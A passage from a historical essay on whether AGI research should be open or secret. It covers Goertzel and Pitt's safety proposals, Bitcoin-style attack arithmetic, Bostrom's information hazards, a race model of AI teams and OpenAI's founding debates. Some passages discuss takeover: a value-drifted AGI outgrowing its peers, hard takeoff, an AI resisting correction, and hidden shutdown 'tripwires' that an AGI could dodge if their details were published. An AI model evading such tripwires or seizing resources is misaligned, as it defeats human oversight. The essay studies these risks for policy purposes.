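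Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same survey to study why people preferred one answer to another. Participants had written and rated criteria for good answers, and the researchers kept about 15,000 of them for 986 questions. Some contradicted each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The team published the full set and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per question. The shorter version resembles CAV on a small scale because it is compact, consistent and close to what most people said. Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant views in the group, which is also a weakness of CAV.

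They tested the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, getting about 75% of the comparisons right. So a short list of agreed values can describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but still predict a particular person's poorly.

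These projects come closer to proposal 5 than to proposal 6. In both of the large surveys, participants voted or ranked answers alone, without having to persuade an opponent or help write a compromise. The companies also kept the final decision. Each survey had about a thousand participants, who were judging chatbots rather than choosing the permanent goals of a machine more powerful than any government.

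### Proposal 7: AGIs that correct one another

Goertzel and Pitt took the seventh proposal from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that many AGIs of similar power would be safer than one. If they share roughly the same ethics and one begins to behave badly, the others can step in. The AGIs would need to understand one another's thoughts, which is easiest if they store knowledge as explicit statements in a common vocabulary. OpenCog stored only some of its knowledge this way. Its designers had planned a translation system called Psynese for the rest, but had not built it.

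Under this plan, AGIs with similar designs can check one another easily, but they may also share the same mistake, and then none of them will catch it. Using very different designs makes a shared mistake less likely, but it also makes it harder for each AGI to tell when another has gone wrong.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered running OpenCog on many volunteers' computers. They worried that someone might feed such a network bad information, and pointed to BitTorrent and Bitcoin as networks that keep working as long as most of their members behave well. BitTorrent, a system for sharing files, discourages people from taking without giving because its programs tend to send data fastest to those who send data back. This works because every user needs something from the others, but an AGI that has become much more capable than the other systems may not.

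The comparison with Bitcoin is easier to test, because the digital currency's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated in *Bitcoin* (2008) how well the network resists an attack. Bitcoin's computers record payments in a chain of blocks and compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle. A computer's chance of winning depends on its share of the total computing power. Everyone accepts the longest chain, so a buyer who wants to cancel a payment after receiving the goods must secretly build another chain and make it longer than the honest one.

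If honest computers find the next block with probability *p* and an attacker with less computing power finds it with probability *q*, the attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. This chance shrinks quickly as the seller waits for more blocks. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks the attacker might find during the wait. If the seller waits for five blocks, an attacker with 10% of the computing power succeeds about 0.09% of the time, but one with 30% succeeds 17.7% of the time. After ten blocks, the figures are about 0.0001% and 4.2%. To keep the risk from the stronger attacker below 0.1%, the seller must wait for 24 blocks, or about four hours. The true risks are somewhat higher because Nakamoto simplified the calculation.

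This protection disappears once an attacker has at least half of the total computing power, because Nakamoto's formula shows that such an attacker is certain to catch up eventually. An AGI whose values have changed might control 10 units of computing power while the rest of its community controls 90. If it doubled its power twice while the others stood still, it would have 31% of the total, and after two more doublings it would have 64%. Waiting helps the honest side in Bitcoin because the attacker's share stays the same, but in a community of AGIs it would help whichever member was growing fastest.

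The Bitcoin analogy also makes Goertzel and Pitt's proposal look safer than it is. Bitcoin's computers only have to check signatures and arithmetic, while AGIs would have to judge whether another AGI's conduct was ethical. An attacker with most of Bitcoin's computing power still cannot spend other people's coins, but a dominant AGI would have no such limit. Goertzel and Pitt thought it extremely unlikely that one individual would gain control of enough of a large network to dominate it. But many owners of Bitcoin's computers have combined their computing power in pools, and a few pools have often controlled most of the network's total.

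Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a society of AGIs offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff and changes its values in the process. They hoped that that AGI would have trouble seizing the others' resources, which would give the others time to respond. The proposal is therefore most useful if progress is gradual.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper liked the Bitcoin comparison and suggested an "open morality" project. Members would earn points for good conduct, and a shared ledger like Bitcoin's would record them. Nobody could alter the AGI's highest goal, and changing a lesser goal would require more points the closer it was to the top. The reader had once worried that a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the AGI's memory and turn it evil. Storing many copies of a goal would protect it from that kind of accident, but would not ensure that the AGI interpreted the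 goal correctly or kept consulting the ledger.

### Proposal 8: ethics and software together, and the AGI Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt expected to revise most of their ideas as they learned more. They wanted progress slow enough for researchers to test their ethical theories on each new generation of AGIs and change the designs before going further. They did not know how to make everyone keep to this pace. A world government could enforce it, but they thought history showed the disadvantages of such power.

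Their most striking suggestion was an "AGI Nanny", an AGI of at least human intelligence with extensive power to watch and police the world but little interest in improving or copying itself. It would let most science continue but forcibly stop anyone from creating a much more advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radical brain enhancements too early. It would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough.

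Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why the Nanny could not work, but they asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. Its designers would have to solve much of the friendliness problem before they could safely switch it on. Somebody would also have to decide when humanity had matured enough, and the Nanny would have the power to ignore that decision. The idea is hard to reconcile with the distrust of elites that led Goertzel and Pitt to favour openness, because whoever wrote the Nanny's goals would have more influence than any government.

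Goertzel and Pitt described a further difficulty that open code creates. One team might use OpenCog to build a Nanny while another used a copy of the same code to build a rapidly self-improving AGI. The second team, using software that the Nanny's designers had supplied, could win simply by being less careful.

### Proposal 9: start sooner, while hardware is slow

Goertzel and Pitt's last proposal was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, which they acknowledged was a somewhat ironic way to keep progress measured. They reasoned that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same idea for an AGI would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022. Researchers who started early would therefore have more time to study each stage.

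For example, suppose an AGI needs a million-dollar computer to think as fast as a person. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same money will buy 32 times as much after ten years. A team that finished the software at the start would have one AGI to observe and teach, thinking at human speed, while a team that finished ten years later could immediately run 32 of them, or perhaps one that thought 32 times as fast.

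Proposal 9 partly addresses the concern about spare hardware that a reader had raised in the LessWrong discussion, since finishing the software early would leave less computing power unused. But it helps only if an early start leads to an early finish. Success would also attract money for more computers, as Goertzel and Pitt expected of an AGI Sputnik moment, so hardware might not stay slow for long. And if a modest computer is enough for a hard takeoff, starting early would not prevent one.

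Another reader called the argument "a little shaky" and pointed out that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it. Goertzel and Pitt were open about this, since they gave the argument as their reason for working on OpenCog. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at its weakest step, the assumption that ethics would keep up. They wrote that in 2012 neither funders nor individual researchers paid much attention to the ethics of AGI. If so, speeding up the software could shorten the time available for ethics. Starting the ethical work at once and the software later might have been safer.

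Goertzel and Pitt answered that other people would not wait. They feared that once computers were powerful enough, developers with little concern for ethics would rush ahead by brute force. Yudkowsky had cited much the same fear in arguing that a careful team should finish first.

### Which proposals need open source?

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that some of their suggestions depended on an open approach, but they did not say which. A closed team could adopt nearly all of the suggestions, judging by what each one requires.

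| Proposal | Could a closed team adopt it? | What open code would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several kinds of ethical memory | Yes | Outsiders could look for gaps in the design. |
| 2. Teaching in stages | Yes | Strangers could bring up their own copies, well or badly. |
| 3. Stable top goals | Yes | Critics could find mistakes, but anyone could change the goals of a copy. |
| 4. Slow self-improvement with human advice | Yes, if it consults enough outsiders | Anyone could remove the restraint from a copy. |
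| 5. Links to the Global Brain | Yes, because people need access to the system and not to its code | More people could build ways to connect to it. |
| 6. Consensus between opposed views | Yes | People could check how the software combines their opinions. |
| 7. A community of AGIs | Only partly, because its AGIs would all have the same owner | Volunteers could run independent copies. |
| 8. Ethics and software together | Yes, if it shares what it learns | More people could study the system, but nobody could set the pace. |
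| 9. An early start | Yes | More people could help, and rivals would also move faster. |

The volunteer network in proposal 7 comes closest to requiring open source, since people are unlikely to run and inspect a program on their own computers if its owner will not let them see the code. Even this proposal does not strictly require it, because a company could license its system to several independent organisations. Proposals 5 and 6 need a different kind of openness, in which the public can take part and check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI released data from their surveys while keeping the code and weights of their leading models private.

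Open code would make proposals 4 and 8 harder to carry out. Both depend on developers being willing to wait, and an open project cannot make people who have copied its code wait.

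## 2011 to 2013: secrecy becomes a research question

Goertzel and Pitt asked in 2012 whether a whole project should be open or closed. From 2011 to 2013, people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, began to ask which pieces of information were dangerous and who could safely have them. For example, a team might publish its theory, show an alarming result only to a few trusted researchers, and keep its code secret.

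### Which problems are safe to discuss?

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) does not address the question of secrecy. The institute made "public-facing research" its first priority, hoping that publications would improve its credibility and attract money and talented researchers. With more funding, it wanted to offer prizes for solving important problems and invite professors to spend sabbaticals there. It also promised audited accounts and a whistleblower policy, so by "transparency" it meant openness about how it was run.

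Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern that April and soon became executive director. In *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), he listed dozens of open problems and asked which were safe to discuss. He mentioned a recent debate over whether a scientist should publish his discovery of a virus that "could kill half of humanity", and noted that the answer had been no.

He was evidently referring to Ron Fouchier, whose team in the Netherlands had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists had decades of experience with flu, but even they could not agree for long on what to withhold. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that Fouchier publish his general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The following March the board changed its mind, and the full paper appeared in June 2012.

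Muehlhauser thought AI raised an especially awkward form of this problem. He distinguished safe goals from safe architectures, which include designs that can reliably keep and pursue whatever goal they have. Because such designs could also serve a harmful goal, he expected most work on safe architectures to make an unfriendly AI easier to build. But he also thought nobody could build a friendly AI without that work.

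*AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) introduced a series on strategy in March 2012. A commenter who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most problems, given how much people had already published. He thought safety researchers should give away anything that would make AI safer, because "beggars can't be choosers". But he would not have given everyone an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because a careless owner might fail to contain it. Another reader feared that once people knew how to build oracles, somebody could soon turn one into an AI that acted by itself.

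In April 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) asked whether it was safe to discuss theories of decision-making or strategies involving governments. It also asked how much a Friendly AI team must spend on security and how anyone could be sure that its members would be altruistic.

That June, Muehlhauser (2012) gave a firmer answer in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, writing that the institute should keep much of its technical agenda secret, for the same reasons one might hide "the DNA for a synthesized supervirus". He considered other parts safe to explain and wanted many researchers to work on them. He proposed that Yudkowsky spend a month describing these problems on LessWrong, and that a team of about ten then restate them in academic form. The institute would email the result to people already interested and might also publish it in a journal.

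Muehlhauser did not explain how he decided which problems were safe. His safe list included an improved version of Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every explanation a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. In 2011 he had put the same problem under architectures, the category he thought would mostly help unfriendly AI. He may have thought it harmless because the ideal method needs unlimited computing power, or because stating a problem reveals less than solving it. Without a stated rule, outsiders could not tell whether the institute was withholding work because it was dangerous or because it was unfinished.

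One LessWrong reader thought the comparison with viruses was premature. Scientists know enough about flu to recognise a dangerous experiment, the reader argued, but AGI research was nowhere near that stage. The reader compared the situation to someone shouting at Dmitri Ivanovsky, a pioneer of virology, in 1892 to stop studying viruses until he knew it was safe. This is a good argument against broad secrecy, because people who cannot recognise dangerous ideas will hide many harmless ones, but it is less reassuring about publication, since they will also release some dangerous ones.

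By early 2013 Muehlhauser was saying that the institute had to decide case by case whether to publish its research, and he was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to discuss one particular result. He wanted to share safety research with leading AGI developers while watching for hazards. Asked why anyone should expect the institute's own AGI design to be ahead of the others, he answered that it probably would not be. That admission weakens the case for relying on a private team to finish first. A team that expects to lose can still avoid helping careless rivals by keeping its work secret, but it has to share some of that work with the winner to make the winner's AI safer.

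### Secrets and persuasion

In their written dialogue of early 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about probability theory, whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, and the "Scary Idea" that Goertzel had attacked in 2010. They did not discuss whether AGI code should be public, although Muehlhauser ran the institute and Goertzel led an open-source project.

They came closest to discussing secrecy when Goertzel complained that people associated with the institute often hinted that it had great unpublished discoveries about Friendly AI in its "vaults". He somewhat doubted this but could not rule it out. He also thought his theoretical design, GOLEM, was greater progress towards Friendly AI than anything the institute had published. If some of the institute's work was secret, nobody outside could judge whether the same was true of its work as a whole.

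Goertzel said he would stop building AGI if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity. Commenters on his blog had told him that the institute had already proved this about OpenCog. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but said nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

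This exchange shows a drawback of secrecy that Yudkowsky had not included in his case for a private team. A careful team that wants a rival to stop has to give the rival its reasons. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but banning someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

But some reasons might be dangerous to reveal. In the comments below the second part, a sceptic complained that there was no real argument that AI was dangerous. Another reader answered that formally describing a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would increase the risk. The sceptic called this a "dog ate my homework excuse". The other reader may have been right, because an exact description of a machine that pursues a goal in the outside world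 could be part of a design for one. Still, people can usually explain a danger without providing a design, as Yudkowsky did with his example of an AI that covers the galaxy with smiling faces.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the vocabulary for this discussion. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed AI among the technologies that research could make dangerous. He did not sort the parts of an AGI project into his categories, so the last column of the table is an inference.

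| Kind of hazard | How it arises, according to Bostrom | A possible case in AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone releases specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. | The source code of a working seed AI |
| Idea | A general idea is enough for a capable developer, who can work out the details. | The principle that makes self-improvement work |
| Attention | Someone points out which of many known possibilities is most potent. | A warning that two published techniques would make an AGI if someone combined them |

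A closed project can avoid the first hazard but still create the other two. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible can help others copy it. The "AGI Sputnik" that Goertzel hoped for would give others this help even if OpenCog's code were private.

Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Muehlhauser wrote on a public website that part of the institute's agenda was like the DNA of a supervirus, which may have made that part more interesting to the people he most wanted to keep it from.

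Bostrom's discussion of military research is most relevant to a private team that wants to stay ahead. Suppose a country can keep its weapons secret only until it is about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it develops weapons faster, its lead stays the same and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom concluded that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. A private AGI team whose ideas leak is in a similar position, except that it may not know how far behind its rivals are.

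He also cited evidence that openness can weaken criticism from within. After the US Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings on interest rates, participants seem to have voiced less dissent. Advocates of open AGI had thought mainly about criticism from outsiders. A project could try to keep both kinds of criticism by publishing its designs and letting its staff argue about them in private.

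Bostrom thought that in many cases people should tolerate the hazard rather than keep information secret, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Researchers can also put less effort into discovering something dangerous, which leaves them with less to hide. Releasing more information may help when the danger comes from having only part of it. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials who use access to secrets for personal advancement, and he warned that "secrecy breeds corruption", which was close to Hibbard's fear. Bostrom left the policy question open and addressed openness in AI specifically in his later paper.

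### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how one kind of information could make AI more dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
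2. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

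Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

In this example, two teams have a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1. Team A's capability is 1.2 and team B's is 0.8. The last column gives the average risk over all the capabilities two such teams might have.

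| What the teams know | Team A's safety level | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

With no information, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.99 would raise that chance by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety level.

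When each team knows only its own capability, the best safety level in this example is half that capability. A weak team expects to lose unless it takes risks, and a stronger team also takes some to stay ahead. Team A chooses 0.6 and team B chooses 0.4. These safety levels are also their scores, so team A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

Once the teams know both capabilities, a safety level of 0.6 is too high for team A. Team B could choose 0.1, score 0.7 and win. It would then have only a 10% chance of success, but it prefers that to letting team A succeed. Team A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4 and scores 0.8, which team B cannot beat even with no precautions. Team A still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

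The general rules are short. For *n* teams with enmity *e* and maximum capability *µ*, the winner's safety level is:

- *µ*/(*en*) if nobody knows any capabilities;
- the winner's capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1) if each team knows only its own;
- the winner's lead over the second team divided by *e* if everyone knows everything.

Whenever a rule gives more than 1, the winner takes full precautions.

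In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with the same skills can run very different risks depending only on what they know, a result they found surprising. Complete ignorance in the model is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge, and it is usually safer. They thought complete ignorance was not far from the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

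Teams can be safer when they know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 0.5, the average risk for two teams is 50% with no information, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if both know both capabilities. When skill matters so little, nearly every team that knows only its own capability is weak enough to take risks. A team that also knows its rivals' capabilities may find that it has a comfortable lead and take more care.

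This result concerns knowledge of how capable the teams are, not access to their source code. In the model, information changes what the teams know but not their abilities, whereas published code could make a weaker team more capable. A company could keep its code secret and still make the race more dangerous by announcing its test results.

Publishing code would also affect the race in ways that the paper gives no figures for, but they can be calculated from its formulas. If the code increased the number of competing teams from two to five, the average risks in the first example would rise from 0%, 33% and 42% to 60%, 67% and 67%. If team B used team A's code to raise its capability from 0.8 to 1.1, and both teams knew this, team A's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise from 60% to 90%.

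Sharing might also reduce hostility. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust, and warned that secrecy could hinder this. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the average risks for the original two teams would be 0%, 19% and 23%. But if sharing also raised team B's capability to 1.1, enmity would have to fall to 0.25 to bring the risk back down to 60%. The model therefore supports openness only when sharing makes rivals much friendlier or helps them little.

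The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute had suggested rewarding companies for publishing interim results to reduce arms races. The model is a reason for caution, because such results show each company how close its rivals are. The results could also help a government decide when to intervene, but the model does not include a government. One compromise would be for companies to report progress confidentially to a regulator.

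The model also leaves out the danger Yudkowsky feared most. He expected the disaster to come from people who thought their AI was safe, but the model's teams know exactly how risky their choices are. The teams also don't learn better safety methods from one another. If published research let a team take the same precautions with less delay, openness about safety could reduce the risk even in a fierce race.

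### The bomb and the bomb squad

Some outsiders doubted that the institute understood the danger well enough to know what would reduce it. In a May 2011 call with Karnofsky of GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a paraphrased transcript of the call.

Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much understanding. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected. The actions they associated with defusing it might even be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb". He thought the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

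Karnofsky imagined people who know nothing about bombs thinking up ideas for a bomb squad that might be on its way. He thought they should spend their time on something else. Tallinn answered that intelligence had transformed the planet within 100,000 years, so people who called the institute's work useless should have to prove it. He put his chance of dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage and compared his position to having a terminal disease.

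That is a good reason to work on the problem, but it does not answer Amodei's worry that the wrong work could do harm. This worry gives reasons both for and against secrecy. If the institute had misunderstood the danger, it needed critics who could see its work and correct it. But nobody could be sure which publications were safe if they didn't know what would cause the harm.

Tallinn also suggested research that people might want to hide from the AI itself. He hoped for "tripwires", mechanisms that an AGI would not notice and that would automatically shut it down if it misbehaved. If someone published the details, an AGI that could read them might be better able to avoid the tripwires.

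Karnofsky wanted the institute to prove its ability by producing something useful and harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation software. Tallinn thought this was like demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. But the test suits a secretive organisation particularly well, because outsiders can judge the organisation's competence without seeing any dangerous work.

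### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI, believed it had an airtight argument that the AGI was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience to check the argument. He thought switching the AGI on would still lead to disaster more than 90% of the time, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

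Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. But his objection applies to Hibbard's plan as well as to a private team. Hibbard relied on many people reading a design, and Karnofsky thought that reading was not enough without experiments. He preferred to build AI as a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide. People could then use the tool to study the likely results of a goal before giving that goal to an AI that acts by itself.

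Karnofsky also doubted that publishing a theory of Friendliness would restrain the most dangerous developers. Someone reckless enough to release an untested AGI to gain power would probably not slow down to apply the theory. He thought the world would need security measures against such people instead. His objection applies less to well-meaning researchers who underestimate the danger, because they might change their plans if they read a convincing argument.

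He was equally critical of the organisation. He thought few impressive outsiders had endorsed its specific views, and that it gave low priority to engaging its critics. It set vague goals, such as publishing more papers, and often seemed to blame disagreement on other people's inferior rationality. He also mentioned a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, which he considered a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. Poor internal controls are especially serious in an organisation that expects to guard dangerous research.

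Muehlhauser read a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He replied that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but had not yet been answered in clear writing. He said he was working on both. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Yudkowsky later defended the institute's neglect of tool AI, arguing that tool AI was not the obvious solution Karnofsky took it to be.

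According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt met in person with the institute, by then called MIRI, to discuss its strategy. Yudkowsky said that the community MIRI was trying to gather consisted mostly of people who would do research rather than influence others. New researchers need to know what the open problems are, so MIRI would have to share at least those with them. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most new results private.

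## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI revives the dispute

In 2010 Goertzel estimated that five years of fast work on OpenCog would cost about $25 million. A much richer group took up the case for openness in 2015. On 11 December it announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research company. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in its first few years. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director.

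### A promise with reservations

In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Encouraging publication is weaker than requiring it. OpenAI was also cautious in its certificate of incorporation, which said it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

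Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone and that people who adapted it would not have to share the result. On the day of the launch, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, likewise reported that OpenAI would make any advances public. Altman's terms were looser than OpenCog's licence, because under them a company could sell an improved version of OpenAI's work and keep the source code secret.

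The announcement originally contained another reservation. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release, which said that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website says only "as possible". The original wording left the founders room to withhold dangerous work, though this was hardly apparent from Altman's interview.

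Their main reason for openness was political. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping a "Dr. Evil" who used its software. Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Hibbard had similarly hoped in 2008 that good AIs would stop bad ones.

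### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which became the best-known statement of the case against open AI. It begins by imagining people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts, but a mistake in building it usually blows up half the planet. They send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

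Alexander thought Levy and Altman were worrying about the wrong villain. He expected that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligence, so he wrote that people should "cry tears of joy" if Dr. Evil could reliably do so. He instead described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good, whose name alludes to I. J. Good, knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and is willing to test hers for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first.

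Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the most capable researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving her a lead large enough to allow for her caution. If she publishes her work, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on his supercomputer while she is still testing. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast AI advances.

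Most of these premises come from the Singularity Institute's arguments of the 2000s. Alexander assumed that a hard takeoff was plausible, that an AI would be unsafe unless its designers took great care, that care takes time, and that publication helps careless teams catch up. Yudkowsky had defended the last premise least explicitly, but Alexander made it the centre of his essay. Alexander was less interested in Yudkowsky's conclusion that one small team should try to finish first, and he did not say who should take the role of Dr. Good.

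He argued for a hard takeoff by analogy with evolution. Getting from cows to early humans with spears took about twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He suspected that once researchers had found a few basic principles, perhaps enough for an AI as intelligent as a cow, they could reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons and superintelligence by increasing the number tenfold. Careful tests of the cow-level AI might then be a poor guide to the superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble and might resist correction.

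Copies of the essay differ in how confident he sounds. In the one republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, he says that AIs progress "very quickly, very dangerously". In the version on his blog, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he only asks what would follow if progress were not slow and control were not easy. The argument works with the weaker claim, since a modest chance of extinction may outweigh a large chance of a monopoly.

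Alexander also argued that openness had small benefits. If one company dominated AI, competitors might overtake it, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft. If it grew too powerful, the government could break it up. The company could defeat the government only if its AI became stronger than the US military before officials noticed. That would require a fast takeoff, the scenario in which openness is most dangerous.

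This part of the essay is too hasty. A company can gain power over a government without defeating an army, because it can legally influence officials and voters. Alexander responded to the idea of a corporation secretly becoming stronger than the state with "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He meant that this was better than extinction, but people who expect a slow takeoff have no reason to accept either outcome.

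Alexander's example also concerns a nearly finished superintelligence. In 2015 OpenAI was about to publish research on programs that played games and recognised images, which Dr. Amoral could not have used to end the world. Alexander seems to have seen this, because he ended by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### The petition of 2016

Hibbard and Goertzel responded first together and then separately. In March 2016 they and three colleagues worked with iCog Labs, an Ethiopian AI company, to launch a petition for transparent AI. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, their article introducing the petition, asked developers to be open about what AI is used for as well as how it works.

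The request about use does not require anyone to publish code. The petitioners expected companies to hide persuasion in conversations with AI, and thought people could resist it if they knew about it. They thought publicity about military AI might create pressure for treaties like those on biological and chemical weapons. They also warned that a group that feels it is falling behind may risk the public's safety, which is Alexander's worry about Dr. Amoral. They proposed telling the public, who could then act to prevent this.

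In discussing how AI works, the petitioners repeated the "many eyes" argument and added two others. They argued that people who study and correct one another's code may come to see themselves as one community, which would make them less inclined to race. They also argued that people in poorer countries could adapt open AI to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find it profitable. The petitioners praised OpenAI as a step in the right direction but noted that closed projects had far more money and computing power.

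None of this directly answers Alexander's argument. A public that knows of the danger can act only if it can see the careless developer and has time to respond, and someone who has downloaded a program need not tell anyone what they are doing with it. The petition makes a good case for disclosure by large organisations, but a much weaker one for giving everyone the code.

### Hibbard: code without a computer

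In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) explicitly argued against Alexander's essay. He believed that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so someone with only the code could not build it. He also expected the winner of the race to be using its computers fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for sudden improvement. As in 2008, he thought an AI's need to learn from the world would also slow it down.

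He also replied to Alexander's point about the extra zero. He wrote that it takes about 2.6 steps to get from one neuron to another in mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand. The number stays constant because neurons in larger brains have more connections. In a simple random network, a neuron with *k* connections can reach about *k* neurons in one step and *k*² in two, so *k* must grow roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1/2.6. A network with ten times as many neurons would then need about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, or 24 times as many in total. If AI follows the same pattern, each extra zero costs more than Alexander assumed, but anyone who can pay could still add it. An artificial network may not need to follow the pattern.

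Hibbard's best point is that few institutions would have the computing power to run the program, which removes the amateur from Alexander's story. But Alexander had given Dr. Amoral a supercomputer. Those few institutions might include a reckless company or government, and one would be enough to cause harm. This limit would also weaken as computers became cheaper.

Hibbard therefore added a second defence. He argued that governments could find secret AI projects, because large computers are hard to hide and "AI will be good at detecting secret AIs," and could stop them if public opinion demanded it. This might work in a slow takeoff. But a government that could find and close secret projects could presumably also inspect private ones, and so oversee them without making their programs public.

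Hibbard expected a few large AIs to shape the world, whereas Altman expected openness to produce many equal ones. Hibbard reasoned that a successful AI would earn money, which its owners would spend on more computing power, increasing its lead. He wanted openness so that people could supervise these systems. He most feared social manipulation, since online services already made their money from persuasion. Alexander had said that governments could regulate anyone who used AI to exploit people. Hibbard replied that AI is so complicated that the industry might control its regulators unless an informed public watched both.

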